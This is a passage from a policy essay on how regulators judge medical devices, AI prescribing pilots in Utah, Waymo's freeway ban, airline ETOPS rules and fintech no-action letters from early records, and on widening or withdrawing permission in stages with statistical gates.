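Other metal-on-metal hips did less badly than the ASR but still worse than the usual alternatives. Smith and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2012 that, among younger women in the registry for England and Wales, 6.1% of those with a 46 mm metal-on-metal head needed another operation within five years, compared with 1.6% of those with a 28 mm metal head in a plastic-lined cup. They also found that the effect of a larger head depended on the material. These are their five-year rates for men aged 60:

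| Surfaces | Smaller head | Larger head |
|---|---|---|
| Metal on metal | 3.2% (28 mm) | 5.1% (52 mm) |
| Ceramic on ceramic | 3.3% (28 mm) | 2.0% (40 mm) |

Larger heads lasted longer in ceramic hip implants but failed sooner in metal ones. A regulator who had seen only the ceramic record would have wrongly expected them to last longer in metal too. Good records for a material and for a head size, if they come from different devices, are therefore weak evidence about a device that combines them.

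Metal-on-metal hips were in the FDA's highest risk class. Congress had always meant devices in that class to go through premarket approval, as Ardaugh and colleagues pointed out in comments reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for requiring this approval for the older device types that were still exempt, but the agency had not finished by December 2012. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012), the FDA ordered makers in May 2011 to study the metal hips already on the market. That was nine months after DePuy's recall. The FDA did not require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016.

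A clinical trial before clearance might not have prevented the harm, since many of these hips took years to fail and few makers would run a five-year trial before selling an implant. But the FDA could have cleared the ASR XL only for hospitals that entered every patient in a registry, and could have asked DePuy for results from countries where surgeons were already using ASR implants.

### Recalled predicates and later recalls

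If a predicate's good record counts as evidence about later devices that rely on it, a bad record should count too. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) tested this with Class I recalls, the FDA's most serious kind, which involve a high probability of serious harm or death. The researchers looked at 156 devices that were authorized through the 510(k) route and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of them, and 56 of those (44%) had relied on a predicate that had also had a Class I recall.

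The 44% alone is weak evidence about risk, because every device in that group had been recalled. So the researchers also followed devices in the other direction, from predicates to descendants, and compared them with matched controls. Devices cleared based on a predicate with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves (95% interval 3.6 to 11.4).

*Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (2023) covered 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018 and included the less serious Class II recalls. By the end of 2020, makers had recalled 11.4% of the devices. Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than those whose predicates had none (95% interval 2.8 to 15.8). Fewer than 1% of devices cited such predicates. The two results differ in size partly because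 the studies counted different recalls.

Neither study shows that the descendants inherited a fault. Some kinds of device, such as complicated pumps, may break down more often, in which case both the predicate and its descendants will have more recalls. Matching reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it. The cause matters less than the prediction to a regulator deciding how much evidence to request, because a new device with a recalled predicate is riskier in either case. The regulator can ask the maker to show that it has corrected whatever led to the recall.

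The second study also found slightly fewer recalls among devices whose newest predicate was older. An older predicate's faults have had more time to appear, and makers may have stopped citing predicates that performed badly.

### The case for the route

Most new devices are small variations on old ones. If every new length of catheter needed a clinical trial, patients would wait longer and pay more, and the trials would mostly confirm what doctors already knew. Pai notes that even for low- and moderate-risk devices, the alternative De Novo route is slower and more expensive.

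The best evidence on cost comes from Rogers's study of deregulation, which compared device types before and after the FDA moved them to a lower risk class. When types such as spinal implants and contact lenses moved from the highest class to the middle one, which normally requires 510(k) clearance, patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 200% relative to similar devices. Ten times as many new firms entered, and procedure prices fell by 40% in one university hospital system, according to a summary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Some rates of adverse events rose, but Rogers estimated that the measured benefits exceeded the costs.

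However, the FDA chose which types to move, and presumably chose ones it understood well. Rogers found no sign that these types were already following a different trend before the move, which supports the estimate for them. It is less clear that the same change would work for the types the FDA left in the highest class.

Recall figures do not settle whether the 510(k) route is less safe than premarket approval. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that 97% of recalled devices had come through the 510(k) route, but so do about 98% of all reviewed devices. Devices with premarket approval were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of 510(k) devices, and at 7.3 times the rate for high-risk recalls. Devices with premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with, so their higher recall rate does not mean that clinical trials made them worse.

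Premarket evidence may also predict less than its advocates hope. According to RAPS, Mooghali and colleagues examined 193 high-risk treatment devices approved between 2014 and 2023 and found that most features of the devices, their trials and their reviews had no significant association with later recalls. With so few devices, they could have missed moderate effects, but their result is a reason to put some of the effort into tracking devices after sale.

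The route's main weakness is that equivalence to a predicate carries the same legal weight whether the predicate has an excellent record, a poor one or none. In practice, the FDA has some discretion. According to its guidance, limited testing may be enough for types of device with long histories of safe use, and a pattern of injuries may lead the agency to ask for more. It could apply the same reasoning to individual predicates by requiring every applicant to report how many patients had used the predicate, for how long and with what results.

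### Software that changes after clearance

Almost all AI-enabled medical devices that the FDA has authorised were also cleared by comparison with predicates. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 903 devices authorised by August 2024 and found that 877 of them (97%) had come through the 510(k) route. The public summaries reported a clinical study for 505 devices, but only 53 of those studies were clearly prospective, meaning that researchers planned them before collecting the data, and only 12 of the 53 were randomised. About half of the summaries that mentioned a study did not give its design.

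Equivalence is harder to judge for AI because a program's accuracy depends on the images or readings it receives. The same program may be less accurate at a hospital with older patients or a different make of scanner. Its accuracy can also fall at the same hospital if the hospital replaces its scanner or starts to treat a different population. A regulator would want to know each device's accuracy for different groups, but only 29% of the reported studies gave results by sex and 23% by age.

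Recalls of AI medical devices tend to come early. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 devices, some of them several times, and that 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. That share is high partly because many of the devices were so new that any recall had to be early. But Lee and colleagues also estimated the share of devices still free of recalls after each year, using a method that allows for short follow-up. Their figures imply that about 3.4% of devices have a first recall in year one, 1.6% a year in years two and three, and 0.9% a year in the two years after that. First recalls are therefore most common in the first year even after allowing for short follow-up, so a regulator that can monitor a device closely for only one year should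 choose the first.

Whether missing clinical studies explain the recalls is less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked at the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues:

| Clinical study in the public summary | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Stated that there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
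| Not mentioned | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw recall rate is three times as high without a study. But when Ren and colleagues allowed for other features, the estimated first-year risk for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Hardware was a bigger factor, with makers recalling 12% of devices that combined it with software and 2% of programs sold alone. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link between validation and recalls, with odds of recall 2.8 times as high for devices without validation, but they did not adjust for hardware. Makers that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways. This research justifies asking for validation, but it can't show how many recalls validation would prevent.

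An AI device may also change many times after clearance, and its maker once needed a new submission for each significant change. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a maker carry out specified updates without a new submission for each one. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Changes outside the plan may still need a new submission, and a plan cannot give the device a new intended use.

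For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol could require a test on 1,000 scans not used to train the program, and allow release only if the retrained version still finds at least 90% of strokes and does no worse than before in any age group. If it fails the test, hospitals keep the old version.

With such a plan, the regulator relies on a procedure for producing versions as well as on the record of one version. This resembles the FDA's failed attempt to precertify whole companies but is much narrower, covering one product and a list of changes. Performance could still decline gradually. If each update is allowed to find one percentage point fewer strokes than the last, ten updates could lose ten points, so the limits should be set against the version the FDA reviewed. The FDA already takes this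 approach to predicates, since another maker may claim equivalence only to the version the agency cleared, not to one later changed under a plan. The original maker also needs new test scans from time to time. If it tries 20 retrained versions on the same 1,000 scans and releases the best, part of that version's score will be luck.

### Waymo's move to freeways

Waymo's record illustrates the problem when the product stays much the same but the place changes. Its cars' low rate of injury crashes comes mostly from driving on city streets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and later allowed its cars onto freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. The cars then had trouble with closed roads.

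- In April and May 2026, NHTSA counted 13 cases in Phoenix and San Francisco in which Waymo cars drove into construction zones. Waymo recalled thousands of cars in June to fix the software, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports.
- After incidents on 18 May, the California DMV had already imposed restrictions and Waymo had taken corrective action.
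- In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another seemed to try to get past a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic.
- On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of the repeated entries into zones where people were working, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026).
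- By 17 November Waymo had paused freeway rides in its other markets too. It was the second time that year that safety problems had halted its freeway rides in California, as Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes.

The restriction lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that the DMV had lifted it. Waymo's cars still carry passengers on city streets. The company said it would continue freeway tests with trained specialists in the cars, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

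Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the California incidents, so the incidents would not change its crash rate. But a good average is weak evidence of how a fleet handles a rare situation. Suppose a fleet meets one active closure every 50,000 freeway miles, wrongly enters one in ten, and injures somebody in one of every 50 wrong entries. In 10 million miles it will meet about 200 closures and enter 20. The expected number of injuries is 0.4, so there is a 67% chance of none. Even over a much longer distance, closures would add only 0.04 injuries per million miles, about 1% of Waymo's human benchmark on city streets, although road workers would have good reason to object to a car that drives into one closure in ten.

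The right measure of exposure here is the number of closures the cars meet. By the zero-failure rule, a firm needs about 300 closures without a mistake to show that its cars enter fewer than one in 100. At one closure per 50,000 miles, that would take 15 million freeway miles. The firm could stage 300 varied closures on a test track far sooner, then confirm the result on real roads with a specialist at the wheel. The 13 cases NHTSA counted don't give a rate, because nobody has published how many closures the cars handled correctly.

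City streets have roadworks too, and some of what the software learned there probably carries over. But a car needs nearly seven times the distance to brake at 65 mph as at 25 mph, so a mistake that is harmless on a side street can be deadly on a freeway.

The DMV's order may cause more minor injuries than it prevents, because trips that would have used a freeway now take slower streets, where crashes are more frequent per mile. The DMV still had a strong case, because the incidents continued after a round of fixes and the people at risk were workers on foot. It also limited the ban to freeways, where the problem had appeared, and left the city service alone.

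Waymo's wider pause shows that evidence of failure can apply to other places more readily than evidence of success. A wrong turn into a closure near Burlingame is good evidence that cars with the same software could do it in Phoenix. A million safe miles in Phoenix would be much weaker evidence of how the cars would perform in Burlingame, because they may not have met the same kind of closure.

### A transfer test

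A regulator can treat the hip, the scan-reading program and the robotaxi in the same way, in four steps.

1. **List the differences.** Compare the new case with the one that actually produced the record, not with an intermediate case that borrowed it. The list should cover the product, its version, the people who operate it, the people it affects and the place.
2. **Say which differences could change the risk, and how.** The FDA's "different questions" test is a good model, since it asks whether the change creates a hazard that nobody had to consider before. Engineers who investigated earlier failures should help, as should somebody with no stake in the product. The colour of a car can come off the list quickly. A difference whose effect nobody can explain should stay on it.
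3. **Find evidence on each remaining difference.** Records of other products may help, as may laboratory tests or results from abroad. If two things change at once, the regulator also needs evidence on the combination, as the larger metal hips showed.
4. **Require new exposure where no evidence exists.** It should consist of use that includes the difference.

| Existing record | Proposed use | Difference that matters | Evidence to look for | New exposure if there is none |
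|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal hip with a small head | Same hip with a large head | Wear and metal debris | Registry results for the same size and material | Limited release, with every patient in a registry |
| Scan-reading program in city hospitals | Rural clinics with older scanners | Image quality, older patients | Accuracy on the clinics' past scans | A trial in which doctors read every scan first |
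| Robotaxi on city streets | Freeways | Speed, closures, stopping in a lane | Staged closures and simulations | Freeway miles with a specialist at the wheel |

The hardest disagreements will come at the second step, because a firm gains by calling a difference trivial and a cautious official can call any difference important. Before the new use begins, the firm should say what results would prove it wrong about a difference, such as a single entry into any of the first 300 closures. Evidence from early sites should also count for less at this stage, because those sites often do better than later ones even when the product is identical.

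A difference judged harmless at one step may matter at a later one. If early surgeons use a new hip only in patients of average build, for example, size has to be considered again when other surgeons offer it more widely. The regulator should therefore note which earlier record it relied on for each decision and which differences it judged harmless. If a predicate later fails, the regulator can then find every product cleared on the basis of that predicate's record and check those with the same weakness first. In the study of Class I recalls, researchers found that 104 recalled devices had supported the clearance of 265 others.

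## Widening permission in stages and withdrawing it

Once a regulator has decided which uses an early record supports, it can widen permission in steps, with a stage gate before each one. Utah is doing this with AI systems that prescribe medicine. The state has published many of the terms and some early results, so outsiders can work out which problems the gates would catch.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

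Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend certain state rules for a company. In October 2025 it signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions that a licensed professional has written. The service opened in January 2026 with about 190 medicines, none of them controlled substances. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle or label. The system then looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database and asks about side effects, other medicines and changes in health. Finally, it recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

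Two later pilots have similar steps. Legion's system renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, and must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. Nolla's system writes new prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, October 2026). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists a fourth pilot, with August AI.

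| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5% to 10% each month | Monthly random sample | Weekly sample |

Doctronic's column follows the signed text, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The company described a stricter first phase to Nolan (2026), in which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. That would be a much better test, because the agreement's 250 patients, spread over 190 medicines, average 1.3 per medicine, and a pass would depend almost entirely on the common ones. With nine categories, doctors would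 check 2,250 renewals before the whole list moved on. But the company also described a weaker second phase, in which doctors check a random 10% of renewals instead of all of them. If 10 of 1,000 renewals were wrong, a 10% sample would have a 35% chance of missing every one.

Only Legion's terms include a published pass mark. According to a summary from the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company will measure, including how often doctors agree with the system, but gives no pass mark.

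### The first nine months

In May 2026 the state released results from Doctronic's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor. The physicians thought 69% of those referrals were appropriate and the rest were too cautious. They therefore agreed with about 85% of all the AI's decisions.

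Doctronic has since publicised a 97% agreement rate, which also appears in the May results. A second physician reviewed each renewal that the first did not approve, and the 97% includes every case in which either physician agreed with the AI. Seeking a second opinion only after a disagreement can only raise the rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the renewals that the first approved, and had objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have agreed with the AI in about 86% of cases. A fairer method would send a random sample of all cases to two physicians who do not know each other's decisions.

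The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the physician would probably not know about it either. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarises a commentary by the health-law scholar Michelle Mello, who noted that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation. The state has since started one. Its reviewers are ten volunteer clinicians, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

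Nonalgorithmic also describes state figures that journalists obtained and KUER, a Utah public radio station, published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, or about a quarter. That share is so far below the 72% that the two figures seem to have different denominators. The 2,317 requests may include some from people who gave up, failed the identity check or wanted a medicine that was not on the list. To judge whether the service widens access to medicine, the state needs to know how many people left at each step and whether they got their medicine elsewhere.

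Both physicians disagreed with the AI, and had safety concerns, in 13 of the reviewed renewals. If the reviewed renewals were the same ones the AI completed, those 13 are more than 2% of the total, which would be enough on its own to fail Legion's first gate. An agreement rate of 91%, or even 97%, would also fail it. But Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase in August, seven months after it opened, so doctors could stop a bad renewal before it reached a pharmacy.

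### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the state's AI prescription-renewal pilot, which the board had learned of only after it went live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The board's main medical objection was that a renewal is also a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and ask whether the medicine still works. Without that check, a patient might stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In March, the board's chair, Alan Smith, had told a meeting he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths" (KUER, *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026).

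The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care, because several medical professionals had vetted the plan and a doctor was reviewing every renewal. They kept the power to change or cancel the pilot "if safety benchmarks are not met" and invited the board to examine the data.

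That reply is persuasive about the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about the later ones, when a renewal may go out before any doctor sees it. A promise to cancel if the system misses its benchmarks is also hard to enforce when the agreement gives no figure for them. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the five people overseeing the programme were AI specialists, none of them doctors. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. The AI office later set up a joint working group with the board.

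The office had also begun to revise the pilot. Its *Policy Memorandum* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), dated 6 May, proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and requiring patients on certain blood thinners to answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The memorandum states that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with these proposals and with the list's inclusion of levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that doctors adjust with blood tests.

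The memorandum reasonably argues that requiring the AI to see a patient's full medical record would hold it to a standard that some existing services do not meet. Ordinary renewals are often hurried, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill without a doctor's approval. The office admits that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine her. The state could compare the AI with doctors directly by mixing their ordinary renewals with the AI's and not telling reviewers which were which. If reviewers also approved only 91% of the doctors' renewals, the AI's 91% approval rate would look much better.

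### What a 98% gate can detect

Legion's first gate allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, since five would make exactly 98%. A bank's risk model stays in the green zone on the same terms, with no more than four exceptions in 250 days, so the chances of passing are the same. The second gate allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000. If each request is independent, the chances are:

| True rate of agreement | Passes first gate | Passes second gate | Passes both |
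|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

The second gate is far better at catching a weak system, but doctors review the prescriptions only after they have gone out. A system with 97% agreement that got through the first gate by luck would issue about 30 disputed prescriptions in the next 1,000. The tenth disagreement makes a pass impossible, so the regulator would know the system had failed after about 333 requests, provided that doctors reviewed cases within days.

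A longer first stage would prevent more of this. If the rule allowed up to ten disagreements in 600 requests, a system with 99% agreement would pass 96% of the time and one with 97% agreement only 3% of the time. The extra 350 cases would take up doctors' time but put few patients at risk, since a doctor still sees each prescription before it goes out.

The regulator also needs a rule about retests. If a firm that fails can try again with another 250 requests, a system with 98% agreement has an 82% chance of passing at least once in three attempts, and one with 97% agreement has a 34% chance. A firm that fails should have to explain the disagreements, fix their cause, and then take a longer test.

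A system can also improve its score by approving only easy cases and passing the rest to doctors. After the gate, it may be adjusted to approve more cases. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many referrals the physicians thought too cautious. About nine in every 100 requests are referrals of this kind. The earlier version would not approve them, so its record with approvals is weak evidence about them. The tuned version should have its own review period for such cases, even if the rest of the service moves to the next stage.

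### Agreement and harm

High agreement between a doctor and an AI does not show that patients do well. Both may approve a drug that later damages a patient's kidneys, or they may disagree over a question that doesn't affect her health. Doctronic rates the risk of each disagreement, and *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's update after about three months, reports none above "minor-to-moderate". A gate should use those ratings, because under Legion's published figures a system could pass with one dangerous disagreement and fail with five trivial ones.

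Counting serious harm directly would take many more patients. By the zero-failure rule, if none of 250 patients is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. With only Nolla's first 100 patients, it could be as high as 3%. A mild skin cream might reasonably pass on that evidence, but a blood thinner should not.

Even those limits depend on the company hearing of every harm. The agreement requires Doctronic to report complaints and any adverse outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who goes to hospital with a bleed has little reason to tell a chatbot, and the hospital may not know who renewed her medicine. The company's terms of service have also required patients to settle disputes through individual arbitration, which is usually private. In its May memorandum, the office objected to other terms that denied liability for malpractice and capped damages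 at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. It proposed removing the denial of liability and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Those changes would protect patients and might also reveal more failures.

To measure outcomes properly, the state could use hospital and insurance records to compare everyone who requested a renewal with similar patients who went to a doctor. If 2% of patients who see a doctor go to hospital within 90 days, detecting a rise to 3% would take about 3,800 patients in each group, more than the number of requests Doctronic received in nine months. The groups might still differ in other ways, and the office admits it does not know how people who choose the service differ from those who do not. Offering the service to a random half of the patients who ask for a renewal at a large clinic would solve this problem.

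The benefits need the same follow-up. The state hopes that easier renewals will keep people on their medicines, but it had no robust evidence of this when it published its early update. Without such evidence, a regulator cannot judge how much risk is worth accepting.

### How twin-engine airliners earned longer routes

Aviation has used stage gates on a larger scale and chosen better what to count. From the 1950s, American rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the speed they could fly on one engine, so that if one engine failed, the crew would not have to rely on the other for long. By the 1980s jet engines failed much less often, and airlines wanted to fly twins across the Atlantic. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out how an airline could get approval for diversions of up to 120 minutes. In 1988 it added a 180-minute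 stage.

An airline normally needed 12 months of experience with the aircraft and engine for the first step, and another 12 months of flying under the 120-minute limit for the second. The aircraft-engine combination also needed a record of its own, usually at least 250,000 engine-hours across all the airlines that flew it. The FAA wrote the approach into its regulations in 2007, with these limits on how often engines may shut down in flight:

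| Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance that the other engine stops during the diversion |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 in 100,000 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 5.5 in 100,000 |

The last column multiplies the permitted rate by the length of the diversion. At 0.02 per 1,000 hours, for example, three hours on the remaining engine carry a risk of 0.06 in 1,000. Each longer permission requires a more reliable engine, so the risk on a single diversion does not grow. Utah's pilot programs do not require dangerous errors to become rarer as doctors supervise less.

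Engine shutdowns are also worth counting because they are common enough to measure, directly connected to the feared accident, and hard for a pilot to overlook. Most importantly, airlines could collect the evidence on short routes, where an aircraft that lost an engine could soon land. The first phase of Utah's pilot programs has the same advantage, since the regulator can learn from an error that a doctor catches before it harms the patient.

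The evidence was still limited. An engine type with five shutdowns in 250,000 hours would just meet the 180-minute standard, but the 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 0.006 to 0.047 per 1,000 hours. The calculation in the table also assumes that the two engines fail independently, but contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake could stop both. The FAA therefore limits when one mechanic can do the same work on both engines during a single visit.

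Monitoring continues after approval. For flights under the 180-minute limit, an airline that averages more than 0.03 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours over the last 12 months must look for common causes and report to the FAA within 30 days. It does not automatically lose permission, because a small airline can exceed that rate with a single failure. Three twin-engine aircraft that each fly 4,000 hours a year log 24,000 engine-hours, so one shutdown gives a rate of 0.042.

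The FAA can also shorten the limit instead of removing it. In April 2018 it cut the longest permitted diversion from 330 minutes to 140 for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines. Engineers had found that compressor blades could crack, and that running one engine hard for a long time after the other failed might break them. The aircraft kept flying, on routes closer to airports. Utah's plan to drop flecainide while keeping other medicines also narrows permission without ending it, as did California's order taking Waymo's driverless cars off freeways but not city streets.

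Regulators can also grant wider permission on the basis of testing instead of service experience. The FAA approved Boeing's 777 for 180-minute diversions when it entered service in 1995, after unusually extensive testing that included running an engine through 3,000 simulated flights. Researchers could similarly test an AI prescriber on thousands of old renewal requests for which they already know what happened to the patient. Doctronic's application included an earlier study in which its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care consultations. But deciding how to treat a new complaint is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become unsafe, and Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study.

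### Upstart's letters

In September 2017 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its first no-action letter, to the online lender Upstart. Upstart's model judged applicants partly on their education and employment, and the company wanted some assurance that the bureau would not treat this as illegal discrimination. The letter ran for three years, and in return Upstart agreed to test its lending decisions and share the results.

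The bureau published some of the results in August 2019. Upstart's model had approved 27% more applicants than a conventional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. Approvals rose for every racial and ethnic group tested. Upstart itself ran the comparison, which measured access to loans but not how borrowers fared after taking them.

In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, submitted applications to Upstart that were identical except for the university listed. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid nearly $3,500 more over five years on a $30,000 loan than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the method. The bureau had tested whether the new model performed better than an old one, while the advocates tested whether it treated similar applicants alike. Both results could be correct, since a model can approve more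 people in every group than its predecessor and still charge some of them more because of where they studied.

The bureau issued a second three-year letter in November 2020 but ended it in June 2022 at Upstart's request. Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model without waiting for the bureau to review them. Three months later, the bureau withdrew its policy on such letters because it had concluded that the policy was not working as intended.

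Upstart could leave because it could lend without the letter. It gave up only some legal comfort, whereas an airline that stops reporting engine shutdowns loses its long routes, and Doctronic could not lawfully renew prescriptions without its agreement. When Upstart left, the bureau lost its special view of the model just as the model was about to change. Before granting a benefit that a firm can do without, a regulator should have the firm promise to keep reporting for a fixed time after it leaves.

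### How a pilot's record enters the law

Utah's AI office reports its findings to the state legislature, which can then change the law. The European Union's AI Act gives a company's record a more formal role. When a company finishes a test in one of the national sandboxes that the Act requires, the supervising authority writes an exit report on the company's activities, the results and what the authority learned. The company can use the report as evidence that its system complies with the Act. Authorities and the bodies that certify high-risk systems must take the report "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up their assessments to a reasonable extent.

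An exit report comes from a public authority that watched the test, so it should be more reliable than a company's own account. But it covers one version of a system, tested under supervision, and a certifier would need to find out what has changed since. The published reports may also suffer from survivorship bias, because a report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree, and companies will be keener to publish good ones. The Act would be more useful to other regulators if it also required a short public entry for every test, including those that a company abandoned or an authority stopped.

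Few of these reports can have influenced a decision yet. The Act as adopted in 2024 required each member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to move that deadline to 2 August 2027. They also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Governments therefore have time to decide what an exit report must contain. At a minimum, it should record the version tested, the amount of use, every failure and the success criteria the company and the authority agreed in advance.

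### Why pilots are hard to end

The economist Scott Wallsten argues in the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End* that a pilot creates supporters before it produces much evidence. Companies invest, customers come to depend on the service and officials build routines around it. By the time results arrive, ending the pilot would hurt an organised group that did not exist when it began. The debate then turns to how to change the programme, and nobody seriously considers stopping it.

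Wallsten's main example is a band of American radio spectrum that the military shares with commercial users. In 2014 a member of the Federal Communications Commission called it "one big experiment" that the agency could alter if it disappointed. The sharing technology has worked, with little interference. But more than a decade later, people still disagreed about how to measure success, and companies that had invested under the rules were asking the agency not to change them.

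Utah's pilots are beginning to gain supporters of this kind. Doctronic describes repeat use as "off the charts" and wants to add medicines, and two large local health systems have joined the state's programme. The agreement with Doctronic was to run for 12 months from its signing in October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year. The service was still available in November 2026, so the state has probably extended the agreement. A regulator should not treat such an extension as evidence that a pilot succeeded, because it may only mean that nobody was ready to decide.

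Pilots do sometimes end. At the end of 2025, Texas closed a programme that coordinated care for people covered by both Medicare and Medicaid, and moved its members to other arrangements. In December 2024, the US patent office let a pilot for reconsidering rejected applications expire, after extending it repeatedly since 2013. Wallsten thinks the Texas programme ended because its members had somewhere else to go, and the patent pilot ended because it never had supporters strong enough to save it.

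A pilot with an expiry date lapses unless the company proves that it has succeeded, so weak or disputed evidence ends it. Without an expiry date, the pilot would continue on the same evidence until somebody proved that it had failed. Wallsten recommends settling the burden of proof, the decision rules and the terms of exit before the pilot attracts supporters, but doubts that governments can always stick to them. People often call a policy an experiment because they could not agree on what success would mean.

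Publishing the rules at least makes it visible when a government breaks them. For a pilot like Doctronic's, they might look like this:

| What happens | What the regulator does |
|---|---|
| Disagreements exceed the limit for the current phase | Returns the service to review before sending |
| A renewal probably caused serious harm | Suspends that medicine at once and checks every similar renewal |
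| The company changes the model or what it may approve | Restarts the count for the cases affected |
| A monthly report is late or leaves out cases | Stops counting that month towards the next phase |
| The term ends without enough evidence on outcomes | Lets permission lapse, or extends it once without widening it |

Setting the limits early matters more than choosing exactly the right ones. A regulator will sometimes have a good reason to depart from them, such as a shortage of doctors that makes a mediocre service better than none. In that case, it should publish the reason and the evidence, and ask someone who did not approve the pilot to review the decision.

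The regulator also has to plan for the people who rely on the service. Patients who lost their only convenient source of blood-pressure tablets overnight might go without, and officials who expect that would hesitate to end even a bad pilot. Utah could instead stop accepting new patients and have a doctor review one last renewal for each existing patient, giving them up to 90 days to find another prescriber. Doctronic has more than 100 physicians in the state who could do this, and the agreement could require the company to pay for the reviews.

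## General-purpose AI models and the limits of early deployment as evidence

Each system in Utah's prescribing pilots has a narrow job, so the state can define a mistake and count how often it happens. A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, may draft a contract for one person, answer a medical question for another and write software for a third. Developers have long argued that releasing such models gradually is the best way to find their faults. Early use has exposed some faults, but it is poor evidence about the harms that worry people most.

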